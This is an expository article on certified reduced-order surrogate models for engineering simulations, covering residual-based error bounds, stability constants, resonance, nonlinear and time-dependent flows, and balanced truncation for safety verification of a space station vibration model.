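# Reduced-order surrogate models with guaranteed error bounds, and whether learned models can have them

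## What a certified reduced-order model is

A reduced-order model is a small system of equations that approximates a computationally demanding simulation. Engineers build one when they need to run the same simulation many times with slightly different inputs, such as a different material or shape. A certified reduced-order model also gives, with each answer, a proven upper limit on how far that answer is from the full simulation's result.

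The slow simulation, or full model, usually starts from a partial differential equation, which relates a quantity such as temperature to its rates of change in space and time. A computer cannot store the temperature at infinitely many points, so the engineer covers the object with a fine mesh and solves for the values at the mesh points. This turns the differential equation into an algebraic system with thousands or millions of unknowns. Specialists call this system the "truth", although it only approximates the differential equation.

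A surrogate is any model that predicts the full model's answer with much less computation. A learned surrogate is a function, now often a neural network, fitted to the results of a few hundred runs of the full model. A reduced model instead keeps the governing equations. The engineer solves the full model for a few well-chosen inputs, stores the solutions, and approximates every later answer as a weighted sum of these stored solutions, which are called basis functions. The original equations determine the weights, so twenty stored solutions leave only twenty unknowns. This can work because the solutions that arise as the inputs vary make up a tiny part of all conceivable temperature fields, and with only one varying input they form a single curve.

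Rozza, Huynh and Patera (2008), in *Reduced Basis Approximation and a Posteriori Error Estimation*, describe two situations that call for such models. The first is when an answer is needed on the spot. For example, an inspector who suspects a crack in a concrete support shakes or heats the support, infers the crack's position from the response, computes the load at which the crack would spread, and changes the installation accordingly. The second is when a large calculation repeats a smaller one, often tens of thousands of times, as when a fatigue model follows a growing crack and needs a new stress value at each step.

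Certified reduced-order models can save a lot of computation. In a three-dimensional elasticity example with four varying inputs, Rozza and colleagues replaced about 27,000 unknowns with 22. Preparation took as much computation as 54 runs of the full model. Each query then ran roughly 500 times faster than the full model, including the time to compute the error bound. Preparation and ten thousand queries together would thus take about as much computation as 74 full runs. They concede that the factor of 500 is probably too optimistic, because their full model used simple finite elements and a direct solver, and better methods would be faster.

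### From computer budgets to certificates

The method came out of structural engineering, where it was developed to cut the cost of analysis. *Global function approach in structural analysis* describes how new space and energy technology drove a demand for accurate analysis that engineers could not always meet within their budgets for computer time. Noor and Lowder (1975), in *Approximate Reanalysis Techniques with Substructuring*, already used the name "reduced basis method" for a way to do the repeated analysis that automated design requires. They approximated the displacements of a modified structure by a weighted sum of sensitivity vectors, one for each design variable. Around 1980, Almroth, Noor and others applied similar ideas to nonlinear problems, such as the behavior of plates that have already buckled.

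Mathematicians then studied the method's error. Porsching (1985), in *Estimation of the error in the reduced basis method solution*, proved that this error is dominated by an approximation error, which depends on how well the chosen basis can represent the solution. He derived estimates for several kinds of basis. Results of this type explain why the method should work, but they do not give the inspector a numerical error bound for the crack she is examining.

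A few early papers tried to compute errors for individual answers. According to Rozza and colleagues, these methods did not carry over efficiently or rigorously to partial differential equations, because they required too much computation, measured the residual in unsuitable norms, and did not account for stability. Most early reduced models therefore stayed close to their stored solutions and varied only one input.

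Anthony Patera at MIT, Yvon Maday in Paris and their colleagues supplied the missing parts in the early 2000s. *Reliable Real-Time Solution of Parametrized Partial Differential Equations* combines a small basis with "inexpensive yet sharp and rigorous bounds" on the error of the output, and splits the computation into a slow offline stage and a fast online one. By 2015, Hesthaven, Rozza and Stamm had published a monograph on the subject, *Certified Reduced Basis Methods for Parametrized Partial Differential Equations*.

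### The residual inequality

The argument behind the certificate takes a few lines. Write the full model as a linear system

A u = f,

where f holds the known sources or loads and u the unknown values at the mesh points. Suppose that the matrix A is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, as it is in heat conduction and elasticity, and let λ be the smallest of them. Now take any approximate answer û and put it into the equations. What is left over is the residual,

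r = f − A û.

Anyone can compute r without knowing u. And since f = A u, the residual equals A e, where e = u − û is the error. Taking the dot product of both sides with e gives

e · A e = e · r.

The left side is at least λ‖e‖², because A stretches no direction by less than λ. The right side is at most ‖e‖ ‖r‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖e‖ leaves

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / λ.

The right-hand side is the error bound. The number λ is the stability constant, which determines how large the error can be for a residual of a given size. For matrices of this kind, it is called the coercivity constant. If A is not symmetric or its eigenvalues are not all positive, its smallest singular value replaces λ and is called the inf-sup constant. Hesthaven and colleagues prove the same inequality for differential equations, using norms suited to functions rather than lists of numbers.

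A system with two unknowns shows all of this at work. Think of a rod whose ends stay at temperature zero, with heat entering at the first of two interior points. The temperatures x and y at those points satisfy

2x − y = 1 and −x + 2y = 0,

so the exact answer is (2/3, 1/3). The matrix has eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 3 in the direction (1, −1), hence λ = 1.

A reduced model with the single basis vector (1, 1) can only produce answers with x = y. It replaces the two equations above with their sum, x + y = 1, so it returns (0.5, 0.5). The residual is (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.707. Dividing this length by λ = 1 gives an error bound of 0.707, while the true error is 0.236.

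Suppose next that a neural network predicts (0.7, 0.3). Its residual is (−0.1, 0.1), so the bound is 0.141, against a true error of 0.047. The derivation of the bound doesn't depend on how û was produced, so the bound applies to the network's answer just as it does to the reduced model's. It is smaller here than for the reduced model because the network's answer is better.

| Approximate answer | Origin | True error | Error bound | Bound ÷ error |
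|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | reduced model | 0.236 | 0.707 | 3 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | network's guess | 0.047 | 0.141 | 3 |
| (0.7, 0.367) | another guess | 0.047 | 0.047 | 1 |

The last column is the effectivity, which is at least 1 for a valid bound and close to 1 for a tight one. For this inequality it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 3 for the rod. The two guesses are equally far from the truth but have different bounds because their errors point in different directions. One error lies along (1, −1), where the matrix magnifies it threefold, and the other lies along (1, 1), where the matrix does not magnify it. Someone who knows only the length of the residual cannot tell which case applies and has to assume the worse one.

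Checking the answer requires the equations, a guaranteed lower limit on λ for the input in question, and the whole solution û. A learned surrogate that predicts only a final output, such as the peak temperature, can't be checked this way because it provides no full solution to put into the equations. Rozza and colleagues compared their reduced model with a polynomial fitted to the output, for a problem with one varying input. The polynomial was more accurate and took less computation to evaluate, but they saw no easy way to get a rigorous and sharp bound on its error. They also expected such fits to become inefficient with more inputs.

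In practice, effectivities are worse than they were for the rod. In a heat-conduction problem with eight varying conductivities, Rozza and colleagues measured average effectivities of about 7 to 14 for the output and maxima of 31 to 73, below a theoretical ceiling of 100. Going from 30 to 40 basis functions cut the largest bound from 0.015 to 0.0012, so ten extra unknowns make up for an overestimate by a factor of twelve.

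A bound can also be too loose to use, but the user can see that it is. In a fracture example, Rozza and colleagues computed the energy that a growing crack releases by subtracting the outputs for two crack lengths 0.01 apart and dividing by 0.01. The division magnifies the bounds a hundredfold. They could see without running the full model that the error bars were too wide with 15 basis functions and considerably narrower with 30.

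### How a bound differs from other measures of accuracy

An error estimate is a computed but unproven guess at the error. Without the stability constant, the length of the residual is only an estimate. It happens to be a valid bound for the rod because λ equals 1. If λ were 0.01, the error could be as large as 1 with a residual of only 0.01.

A subtler failure occurs when the stability constant has been computed but not proved. Rozza and colleagues point out that one classical way of bounding eigenvalues guarantees only that some eigenvalue lies near the computed value, and that eigenvalue may not be the smallest. If such a calculation gave a stability constant of 3 for the rod, the supposed error bound for the answer (0.7, 0.367) would be 0.016, a third of the actual error. Estimates are still useful, for instance in choosing which solutions to store. Both Rozza and colleagues and Hesthaven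 and colleagues accept them for adapting a model but reject them for certifying its answers.

Test-set accuracy, the usual measure for a neural network, describes performance on the inputs tested. It can support a statistical claim about new inputs from the same distribution. The error bound applies to the specific input being evaluated and needs no assumption about where that input came from. This difference matters more when a model has many input parameters. Rozza and colleagues used 5,000 random combinations of the eight conductivities to build their model, but a regular grid of that size would have fewer than three values per conductivity, so nearly every input the model receives in use will be new.

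Finally, an a priori convergence rate is a theorem about how fast the error falls as the basis grows, and it can be stated before computing any answer. For heat conduction with a single varying conductivity, Rozza and colleagues quote a theorem that limits the relative error to exp(−(N − 1)/(M − 1)) for a basis of N solutions at suitably spaced inputs, once N reaches a threshold M. If the conductivity ranges over a factor of 100, M is 27, and with 27 basis functions the bound on the relative error is 0.37. In their numerical test of the one-conductivity problem, six basis functions reduced the error to about one in a million. The theorem is correct but far too pessimistic to serve as a certificate. In 2008 they had no general theorem of this kind for several varying inputs, and relied on the computed bounds.

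### Three gaps between an answer and the world

The inequality bounds the distance between û and u, the full model's answer, but an engineer cares about how the actual concrete support behaves. Three gaps separate the surrogate's answer from that behavior, and each needs different evidence.

- The surrogate gap separates the surrogate's answer from the full model's answer.
- The discretisation gap separates the full model, with its finite mesh, from the exact solution of the differential equation.
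- The modelling gap separates the differential equation from the physical object.

The classical certificate covers only the surrogate gap. In the elasticity example, Rozza and colleagues took a mesh with 106,754 unknowns as exact and found that a mesh with 6,315 unknowns gave outputs about 9 percent off. This figure is only an estimate, from comparing the two meshes on a small number of inputs. The same team then built a reduced model of the coarse mesh with 15 basis functions, and its error bound stayed within 2.5 percent across the sample of inputs used to build the model. An engineer could therefore have a valid 2.5 percent error bound on an answer that is about 9 percent off. Adding basis functions would not help because, as Hesthaven and colleagues warn, the bound keeps shrinking while the answer converges to a poor solution.

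Engineers usually narrow the gap between the full model and the exact equations by choosing a finer mesh than they otherwise would. The time a query takes does not depend on the size of the full model, so the extra unknowns add computation only during preparation. A finer mesh does not by itself give a bound on the remaining gap, but for some problems, including electrical impedance in cardiac ablation, researchers have bounded the error relative to the exact equations.

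More computing cannot close the modelling gap, because the necessary evidence lies outside the equations. If one end of the rod is actually warmer than zero, (2/3, 1/3) is still the exact solution of the two equations and every bound in the table still holds, but a thermometer on the rod will give different temperatures.

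## Resonant waves and natural convection

Heat conduction is an easy case for an error bound because all the eigenvalues of its matrix are positive. For sound and electromagnetic waves, the bound is still the residual divided by the stability constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily close to zero. The equations for fluids are nonlinear, so a small residual does not guarantee that any solution lies nearby, and in a flow that changes with time, a small early error can grow large.

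### The inf-sup constant near a resonance

The Helmholtz equation describes the steady response of a medium to vibration at a single frequency. For a column of air of length 1 it reads

−u″ − k² u = f, with u = 0 at both ends,

where u is the pressure amplitude, f the source and k² the squared wavenumber, which rises with the square of the driving frequency. Multiplying by a test function v that vanishes at both ends and integrating by parts gives

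a(u, v) = ∫ u′ v′ dx − k² ∫ u v dx = ∫ f v dx.

For the rod, the argument took the product of the residual with the error itself. Here that product is a(e, e), which can be zero or negative for a large error e once k² exceeds π², so it gives no bound. Mathematicians call such a problem indefinite. The remedy is to test the error against whichever function v reveals it best. The inf-sup constant is

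β = inf_w sup_v |a(w, v)| / (‖w‖ ‖v‖).

For each possible error w, the supremum is the strongest response over all test functions, and the infimum is the response to the error that is hardest to detect. The residual r(v) = ∫ f v dx − a(û, v) equals a(e, v), so the definition gives β‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the largest value of |r(v)| / ‖v‖. The error ‖e‖ is therefore at most ‖r‖ / β.

In the norm ‖v‖² = ∫ (v′)² dx, β is easy to work out by hand. The natural modes of the column are the sine waves sin(nπx), and the equation multiplies the nth mode by 1 − k²/(n²π²). β is the smallest of these factors in absolute value. At k² = 9.8, just below the first eigenvalue π² ≈ 9.87, the first factor is about 0.007, so a residual of 0.0001 gives an error bound of about 0.014.

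| k² | Factor for first mode | Factor for second mode | β | Bound for a residual of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.873 | 0.493 | 0.0002 |
| 9.8 | 0.007 | 0.752 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 20 | −1.03 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.0002 |
| 39 | −2.95 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

At k² = 20 one factor is negative and coercivity fails, but the bound is as good as at k² = 5. The bound worsens as k² approaches a resonance.

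A resonance also increases the full model's error relative to the exact equation. On a mesh of ten equal linear elements, the first eigenvalue is 9.95 instead of 9.87. At k² = 9.8, the full model's β is then 0.015, about twice the exact value, and its response in the first mode is less than half the true response. An error bound relative to the full model on this mesh would not include this error.

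### Lower limits from small linear programs

A guaranteed error bound needs a value of β that never exceeds the true value. Computing β exactly means solving an eigenvalue problem the size of the full model, and doing that for every query would make the reduced model no faster than the full one. *A successive constraint linear optimization method for lower bounds of parametric coercivity* (Huynh, Rozza and colleagues, 2007) proposes a faster way to compute a lower bound and tests it on elasticity and Helmholtz acoustics.

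The successive constraint method assumes that the inputs μ enter the equations only as multipliers of fixed terms, a = θ₁(μ) a₁ + … + θ_Q(μ) a_Q. The coercivity constant is then the minimum over all w of

θ₁(μ) y₁ + … + θ_Q(μ) y_Q, where y_q = a_q(w, w) / ‖w‖².

A function w with millions of unknowns thus affects the weighted sum only through its Q numbers y₁ to y_Q. The set of attainable vectors y has a complicated shape, but a simpler region can enclose it. Eigenvalue computations for the separate terms confine each y_q to an interval. An eigenvalue computation at any one input μ′ adds the constraint that the weighted sum at μ′ is at least the stability constant there. Minimising over the enclosing region cannot give a larger minimum than minimising over the attainable set, so the result is a rigorous lower limit on the stability constant. The objective and constraints are linear in y,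 so the online work is a linear program with only Q unknowns.

An example with two terms shows how this works. Let the weighted sum be y₁ + μ y₂, and suppose that eigenvalue computations have given a stability constant of 0.4 at μ = 1 and 0.8 at μ = 3. Every attainable pair then satisfies

y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0.4 and y₁ + 3y₂ ≥ 0.8.

Adding the two inequalities and halving the result gives y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 0.6, so the stability constant at μ = 2 is at least 0.6. This bound does not require solving an eigenvalue problem at μ = 2. The two earlier computations also give an upper bound, because each produced an attainable pair (y₁, y₂). If those pairs are (0.1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1), y₁ + 2y₂ equals 0.7 for both, so the constant lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

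During preparation, the algorithm computes both limits on a grid of inputs, finds the input with the largest relative gap, and solves the eigenvalue problem there. It repeats these steps until all the gaps are below a tolerance.

For an indefinite problem, the same procedure applies to β², the smallest eigenvalue of an operator with no negative eigenvalues. Squaring increases the number of terms from Q to Q(Q + 1)/2, so ten terms become 55. Huynh, Hesthaven and Patera (2010) later found a shorter expansion, which makes the optimisation problem smaller.

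### Twelve resonances in an electromagnetic cavity

Chen, Hesthaven and colleagues (2009), in *Improved Successive Constraint Method Based a Posteriori Error Estimate for Reduced Basis*, tested the method on a square cavity with conducting walls. A source in the left half drives the electromagnetic field at a fixed frequency. The two inputs are the permittivity (between 2 and 6) and permeability (between 1 and 1.2) of the material in the right half. Twelve lines of resonance cross this range of inputs, and β is zero on each.

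On a grid of 16,929 input pairs, the original method needed 6,817 eigenvalue computations before its lower limit on β² was everywhere at least a fifth of the upper limit. The lower limit sometimes fell back to zero because, at neighbouring inputs without an eigenvalue computation, the method required only that the weighted sum be non-negative. Chen and colleagues replaced this zero with the lower limit proved in the previous round. The limits then could not get worse from one round to the next, and 4,855 computations were enough. Because the limits on β² differ by at most a factor of five at the grid points, the gap between them inflates the error bound there by at most √5, or about 2.2.

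The certificate needed far more preparation than the reduced model. Chen and colleagues built their basis from 50 full solutions but solved thousands of eigenvalue problems for the stability constant. Adding a third input, a slight absorption of energy in the material, raised the number of eigenvalue problems to 36,363. They name problems with many inputs as the main open difficulty, because grids of this kind then require a great deal of computation.

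Three of their test inputs, all with 30 basis functions, show how the bound loosens near a resonance. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Lower limit on β | True error | Error bound | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 | 0.00000063 | 0.000043 | 68 |
| 0.025 | 0.00000028 | 0.000083 | 300 |
| 0.0047 | 0.0000014 | 0.0040 | 2,900 |

From the first row to the last, the true error roughly doubles while the bound grows 93-fold. The residual accounts for a factor of about three in that growth, and the stability constant for a factor of 28. The residual in the last row evidently contains little of the resonant mode, but the bound has to cover the worst case, as it did for the rod.

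Over 1,300 test inputs, the worst true error was around 0.00001 and the worst bound was around 0.01. Chen and colleagues argue that a bound of 0.01 is still meaningful because the full model's own discretisation error is about that large near the singular points of the field. The effectivities hardly changed as the basis grew, so a user who needs a tighter bound can add basis functions. Solving a system of 30 unknowns took less than a thousandth of the full model's computing time. In *Certified Reduced Basis Methods and Output Bounds for the Harmonic Maxwell's Equations*, Chen, Hesthaven and colleagues also bound the error of a general output and allow different approximation spaces for the field and for an auxiliary problem used to measure how errors affect the output.

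### When a small residual proves that a solution exists

The Navier–Stokes equations for viscous flow contain the product of the velocity and its gradient. Because of this quadratic term, the equations for a steady flow can have several solutions, or none of the kind sought. Bounding the error of an approximate solution therefore requires first proving that an exact solution exists near it.

The Brezzi–Rappaz–Raviart theorem does both. Write the equations as F(u) = 0, and let ε be the size of the residual F(û). The stability constant β is now the inf-sup constant of the equations linearised at û. A further constant γ limits how fast this linearisation changes as one moves away from û. If some solution lies at distance d from û, then

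β d ≤ ε + γ d²/2.

The last term comes from the nonlinearity. When 2γε < β², the inequality rules out a whole range of distances, so any solution is either very close to û or far away. The theorem adds that exactly one solution is close, and that it satisfies

‖u − û‖ ≤ (β/γ) (1 − √(1 − 2γε/β²)).

The equation u² − 2 = 0, which has a single unknown, illustrates the condition. At the guess u = 1.4, the residual has size ε = 0.04, the slope is β = 2.8, and the slope changes at the rate γ = 2. The ratio 2γε/β² is about 0.02, well below 1, so the condition holds. The formula then gives an error bound of 0.01436, slightly above the true error of 0.01421.

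For the equation u² + 0.01 = 0 and the guess 0.1, the residual is 0.02, half as large as before. But the slope is only 0.2, so the ratio is 2 and the theorem correctly gives no certificate, because the equation has no real solution. Dividing the residual by the stability constant would have given a meaningless error bound of 0.1.

The largest admissible residual is proportional to β², so halving β cuts it to a quarter. The constant β falls to zero where a steady flow pattern splits into several or disappears. Near such a point, a model with too few basis functions has no error bound. When the condition holds, the bound is at most 2ε/β, so the nonlinearity affects whether a bound is available much more than how tight it is.

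Veroy and Patera (2005), in *Certified real-time solution of the parametrized steady incompressible Navier–Stokes equations*, developed rigorous bounds of this type for systems already in service. Deparis and Rozza (2008) used the theorem for steady natural convection, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. They varied two parameters and reported errors below 0.1 percent in the chosen outputs, using about a thousandth of the computing time of a parallel finite element solver. *Reduced Basis Methods and A Posteriori Error Estimators for Heat Transfer Problems* covers a cavity heated from the side, with three inputs including the cavity's shape.

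### Errors that grow from step to step

A time-dependent simulation advances in small steps, and each step inherits the error of the one before. Suppose that a step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most 0.1 of its own. Starting from zero, the bound follows

e(k+1) = L e(k) + 0.1.

After 50 steps, the bound is about 1.0 for L = 0.9, exactly 5 for L = 1 and about 116 for L = 1.1. For L = 0.9 it never exceeds 1, however long the simulation runs, but for L = 1.1 it reaches about 13,800 after 100 steps.

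A better reduced model helps little when L is above 1. If additional basis functions cut the contribution of each step from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound for L = 1.1 reaches 116 after 74 steps instead of 50. Each further tenfold reduction delays this by another 24 steps.

*Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation for the time-dependent viscous Burgers' equation* (Nguyen, Rozza and Patera, 2009) derived a bound of this kind for a one-dimensional model of fluid flow. *Reduced Basis Approximation and a Posteriori Error Estimation for the Parametrized Unsteady Boussinesq Equations* (Knezevic, Nguyen and Patera, 2011) extended it to natural convection in two dimensions. The Boussinesq equations couple the Navier–Stokes equations to the temperature, which drives the flow through buoyancy.

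Their bound combines the residual at each time step with a stability constant ρ for that step. Roughly, ρ measures how fast the slowest-decaying disturbance to the computed flow would lose energy. If ρ is positive, all disturbances die out. If it is negative, some may grow, and for constant ρ the bound grows in proportion to exp(−ρt/2). The successive constraint method gives a rigorous lower limit on ρ at each step, using the flow that the reduced model has just computed.

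Unlike the bound for steady flow, this bound has no smallness condition. In a closed container, the quadratic term moves energy around without creating any, so it drops out of the energy balance for the error. The proof excludes domains with an outlet, because fluid can carry energy across the boundary there.

Knezevic and colleagues simulated air in a square enclosure with a cool roof and a small heated pillar on the floor. The Grashof number, the ratio of buoyancy to viscous friction, ranged from 100 to 6,000. At 6,000, the effective Reynolds number, the ratio of inertia to friction, is about 65. They ran the simulation to a dimensionless time of 0.2, long enough for a plume of hot air to rise from the pillar. For a pillar one centimetre high, this time is a little over a second.

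With 33 basis functions, the predicted temperatures above the pillar were accurate, but the error bars were too wide to distinguish the curves for different Grashof numbers. With 66, the error bars were narrow enough. At a Grashof number of 6,000, the air just above the pillar is at first warmer than at 100, but from a time of about 0.13 the circulation brings in cool air from the side walls, and the temperature eventually drops below that at 100. A reduced model without error bounds might have shown the same curves, but its user could not have ruled out that the difference was an artefact.

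A query took about 10 seconds including the bound, compared with 350 seconds for a full run with about 10,000 unknowns. Most of the 10 seconds were spent computing the bound, because the time this takes grows with the fourth power of the number of basis functions, while the time to compute the solution grows with the third power.

In a harder test, Knezevic and colleagues also varied the direction of gravity by up to 0.2 radians. They kept the Grashof number between 4,000 and 6,000, stopped at time 0.16 and used 75 basis functions. Here too the bounds shrank quickly as the basis grew.

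The exponential factor explains why Knezevic and colleagues stopped so early. While building the basis, they used a nominal ρ of −60 at the highest Grashof number. At that rate, an initial error could grow by a factor of about 400 by time 0.2 and about 160,000 by time 0.4. The measured errors grew much more slowly than the bounds because the residual did not excite the most unstable disturbances. They nevertheless state that rigorous bounds remain out of reach for very high Grashof numbers and long times. Their method also produced an upper limit on ρ that was much closer to the true value than the lower limit. Using the upper limit would have tightened the bounds, but they would no longer have been guaranteed.

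### Bounding the whole time interval at once

An error bound can grow exponentially even when the errors cannot. A step-by-step argument assumes the worst growth at every step, but sometimes no disturbance can grow that much twice in a row. For example, in a two-variable system where each step sends (x, y) to (2y, 0.3x), the disturbance (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) after one step, so L has to be 2. The next step turns (2, 0) into (0, 0.6). Over any two steps, every disturbance shrinks to 60 percent of its size. After 50 steps, the step-by-step factor is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, while the actual disturbance has shrunk to about three millionths of its original size.

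In *An Improved Error Bound for Reduced Basis Approximation of Linear Parabolic Problems*, Urban and Patera (2012) avoid this by treating time as one more dimension. They divide the residual over the whole time interval by a single inf-sup constant. For the heat equation, this constant is exactly 1, however long the interval.

They also computed it for two one-dimensional problems in which the step-by-step argument predicts growth. In the first, a current carries heat along the unit interval, and all disturbances eventually decay. In the second, a source strengthens the solution in proportion to its size, faster than diffusion weakens it.

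| Final time | β with a current (strength 100) | β with a growing source (strength 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.0023 |
| 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.00030 |
| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.000040 |

With the current, doubling the final time roughly halves the constant, so for a given residual the bound grows only linearly with time. Urban and Patera put the corresponding constant from the usual energy argument at about 10⁻⁸, which would make any bound too large to be useful.

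With the growing source, the constant falls by a factor of 7.6 for every 0.2 units of time. The source turns the slowest-decaying mode of the heat equation into one that grows at rate 20 − π² ≈ 10.1, and exp(10.1 × 0.2) is also about 7.6. The space-time bound therefore grows as fast as real disturbances do. It avoids the overestimate of the step-by-step argument but still reflects the instability of the system itself, which, as Urban and Patera observe, must show up in any error estimate.

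Yano's *A Space-Time Petrov–Galerkin Certified Reduced Basis Method* extends the idea to the nonlinear Boussinesq equations by combining it with the Brezzi–Rappaz–Raviart theorem. It certifies flows at moderate Grashof numbers that settle into periodic motion. Preparation takes a lot of computation because each basis function is now an entire history of the flow. The residual must also satisfy the smallness condition again, now with the inf-sup constant β for the whole time interval. If β falls exponentially with the final time, the largest admissible residual falls at twice the exponential rate, because it scales with β². In the example with the growing source, β² is already below two billionths at time 1.

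### The limit for chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, typical small disturbances grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal fluctuations. In the classical example, the Lorenz model, a three-equation simplification of natural convection, disturbances grow on average like exp(0.9t). An error of one millionth reaches size 1 after about 15 time units, and an error of one trillionth after about 31, so making the reduced model a million times more accurate only doubles the time for which it can follow the full model's path.

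No tighter inequality can remove this limit, because a valid bound must be at least as large as the true error. Step-by-step bounds usually become useless well before it, and space-time bounds can at best come close to the limit. A certificate can still be useful over short intervals, for example if new measurements regularly reset the state before the error grows much.

Over longer times, comparison with the full model stops being useful, because rounding errors and the finite mesh soon drive the full model's path away from the exact solution of the differential equation too. Two runs of the full model with different time steps will eventually differ as much as the full and reduced models do. Users of such simulations therefore rely on quantities that can remain stable when individual paths do not, such as average temperatures or heat flow over a long period. The bounds described here don't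 certify these averages once the bound on the path has blown up. Certifying them would require a separate proof that the reduced model reproduces the long-run statistics accurately.

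## Proving a space station's vibrations safe from a reduced model

Vibrations in a damped structure die out, so old errors in a reduced model fade too, and an error bound can hold however long the simulation runs. Such a bound can support a safety proof, because if the reduced model stays further from a dangerous value than the error bound under every allowed disturbance, the full model cannot reach that value.

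A common test case is a structural model of the Russian service module of the International Space Station. MOR Wiki's *International Space Station* lists it with 270 states, three inputs and three outputs. The states x describe the motion at one instant, the inputs u disturb it from outside, and the outputs y are the quantities an engineer monitors. They satisfy

x′ = A x + B u and y = C x.

Tran, Nguyen and Johnson (2017), in *Large-Scale Linear Systems from Order-Reduction*, posed a safety problem for this model. Every state starts within 0.0001 of zero. The first input may vary between 0 and 0.1, the second between 0.8 and 1, and the third between 0.9 and 1. The third output must stay between −0.0005 and 0.0005, and the analysis covers 20 seconds.

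Simulating individual cases cannot prove the vibrations safe, because the box of starting states alone has 2²⁷⁰ corners and the inputs can change at any time. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. In the mid-2010s this worked for models with a few dozen state variables, but SpaceEx, a leading tool, did not finish the 270-variable station model within two hours.

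### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation, which Bruce Moore introduced in 1981, ranks the states of a linear system and drops the least important ones. A state matters only if the inputs can excite it and the outputs reveal it. Two matrices measure these properties, the controllability Gramian W_c and the observability Gramian W_o. They solve

A W_c + W_c Aᵀ + B Bᵀ = 0 and Aᵀ W_o + W_o A + Cᵀ C = 0.

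Here, the energy of a signal is the integral of its square. Driving the system from rest to a state x takes input energy of at least xᵀ W_c⁻¹ x. If the system then receives no further input, its output from that point on has energy xᵀ W_o x.

For a system with a single state, x′ = −ax + bu and y = cx, the Gramians are W_c = b²/(2a) and W_o = c²/(2a). Neither means much alone, because measuring x in millimetres instead of metres multiplies W_c by a million and divides W_o by a million. Their product stays the same, and its square root, |bc|/(2a), is the Hankel singular value of the state. For larger systems, the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_c W_o. A change of coordinates makes both Gramians equal to the diagonal matrix of these values. The engineer then keeps the first k coordinates and deletes the others from A, B and C.

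In 1984, Dale Enns and Keith Glover proved a bound on the resulting error:

‖y − y_r‖ ≤ 2 (σ_{k+1} + … + σ_n) ‖u‖,

where y_r is the output of the reduced model and ‖·‖ is the square root of the energy. If the values are 5, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.005 and the engineer keeps two states, the factor is 2 × (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.05. The factor of two is necessary. With a = b = c = 1, the single state above has σ = 0.5, and a constant input of 1 drives its output towards 1. Dropping the state leaves an output of zero, so the error approaches 2σ.

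Space engineers still use the method. Monai (2026) tested it on a nozzle model with 960 degrees of freedom, as part of a study of microvibrations in a small satellite.

### From energy to peak values

The factor of 0.05 limits the energy of the error, but safety depends on the error's peak. A constant input of 1 lasting 100 seconds has norm 10, so the error has norm at most 0.5. A spike of height 5 lasting a hundredth of a second also has norm 0.5, so the energy bound alone does not rule it out. The bound also assumes that both models start from rest, whereas the space station model may start anywhere in its box.

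Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, bound the peak error in two parts, one from the inputs and one from the initial state. For the inputs they use

|error at any time| ≤ 2 Σ (2j − 1) σ_j × (largest input), summed over the discarded states j.

In the example above, the discarded states are numbers 3 and 4, so the factor is 2 × (5 × 0.02 + 7 × 0.005) = 0.27 instead of 0.05. The weights grow with a state's position in the ranking and reach 539 for the last state of a 270-state model, so even tiny Hankel values can add up to a large bound.

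To bound the error from the initial state, they use the fact that the state vector never grows longer in balanced coordinates when there are no inputs, so the initial error bounds the later one. This bound takes little computation, but it is loose if the system starts far from zero.

Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed a more general method in the 2000s. Their simulation function V assigns a number to each pair of states, one from the full model and one from the reduced model. V must be at least as large as the difference between the two models' outputs, and if it starts at or below a limit δ, it must never exceed δ as the models run. The outputs then never differ by more than δ.

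Consider a full model with

x₁′ = −x₁ + u, x₂′ = −10x₂ + u, y = x₁ + 0.1x₂,

where u lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ starts between −0.3 and 0.3. The reduced model keeps only x₁, so its error is 0.1x₂, and V = 0.1|x₂| is a suitable simulation function. Whenever |x₂| exceeds 0.1, the decay is stronger than any allowed input and pulls x₂ back towards zero. |x₂| therefore never exceeds 0.3, and the error never exceeds 0.03. This one argument covers the initial state, all inputs and all times.

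The full and reduced models are approximately bisimilar with precision δ if each can match every trajectory of the other to within δ. A safety proof requires only that the reduced model match every trajectory of the full model to within δ.

Finding a good V for a large system is difficult. Girard and Pappas look for a quadratic function by solving matrix inequalities, and for 270 states such a function has 36,585 unknown coefficients. When Tran and colleagues tried this method on the space station, it ran past their two-hour limit. On a 28-state helicopter model, it gave an error bound of 0.84 when the reduced model kept 20 states, but 160 when it kept 10. They attribute such large bounds to ill-conditioned matrices. Their own tighter bound for the initial state also uses such a quadratic function, but treats each output separately and leaves out the inputs.

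### Enlarging the unsafe set

A bound on the reduced model's peak error lets a verifier use that model to check the full model's safety. Suppose an output must stay below 1.00 and the reduced model's error is at most 0.05. If the reduced output can reach at most 0.90 over all allowed starting states and inputs, the full output can reach at most 0.95, which proves it safe. If the reduced peak is 0.97, the full peak lies between 0.92 and 1.02, so the check doesn't establish whether the full output is safe. This is equivalent to enlarging the unsafe set by the error bound, so that it begins at 0.95, and checking whether the reduced model avoids the larger set.

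When a limit combines several outputs, their error margins add up. If y₁ + 2y₂ must stay below 1 and the errors are at most 0.01 and 0.02, the same sum in the reduced model must stay below 1 − (0.01 + 2 × 0.02) = 0.95.

A reduced model can also prove that the full model is unsafe. If a trajectory of the reduced model reaches 1.07, a corresponding trajectory of the full model reaches at least 1.02. SpaceEx cannot prove the full model unsafe, because the set it computes may include states that no trajectory reaches.

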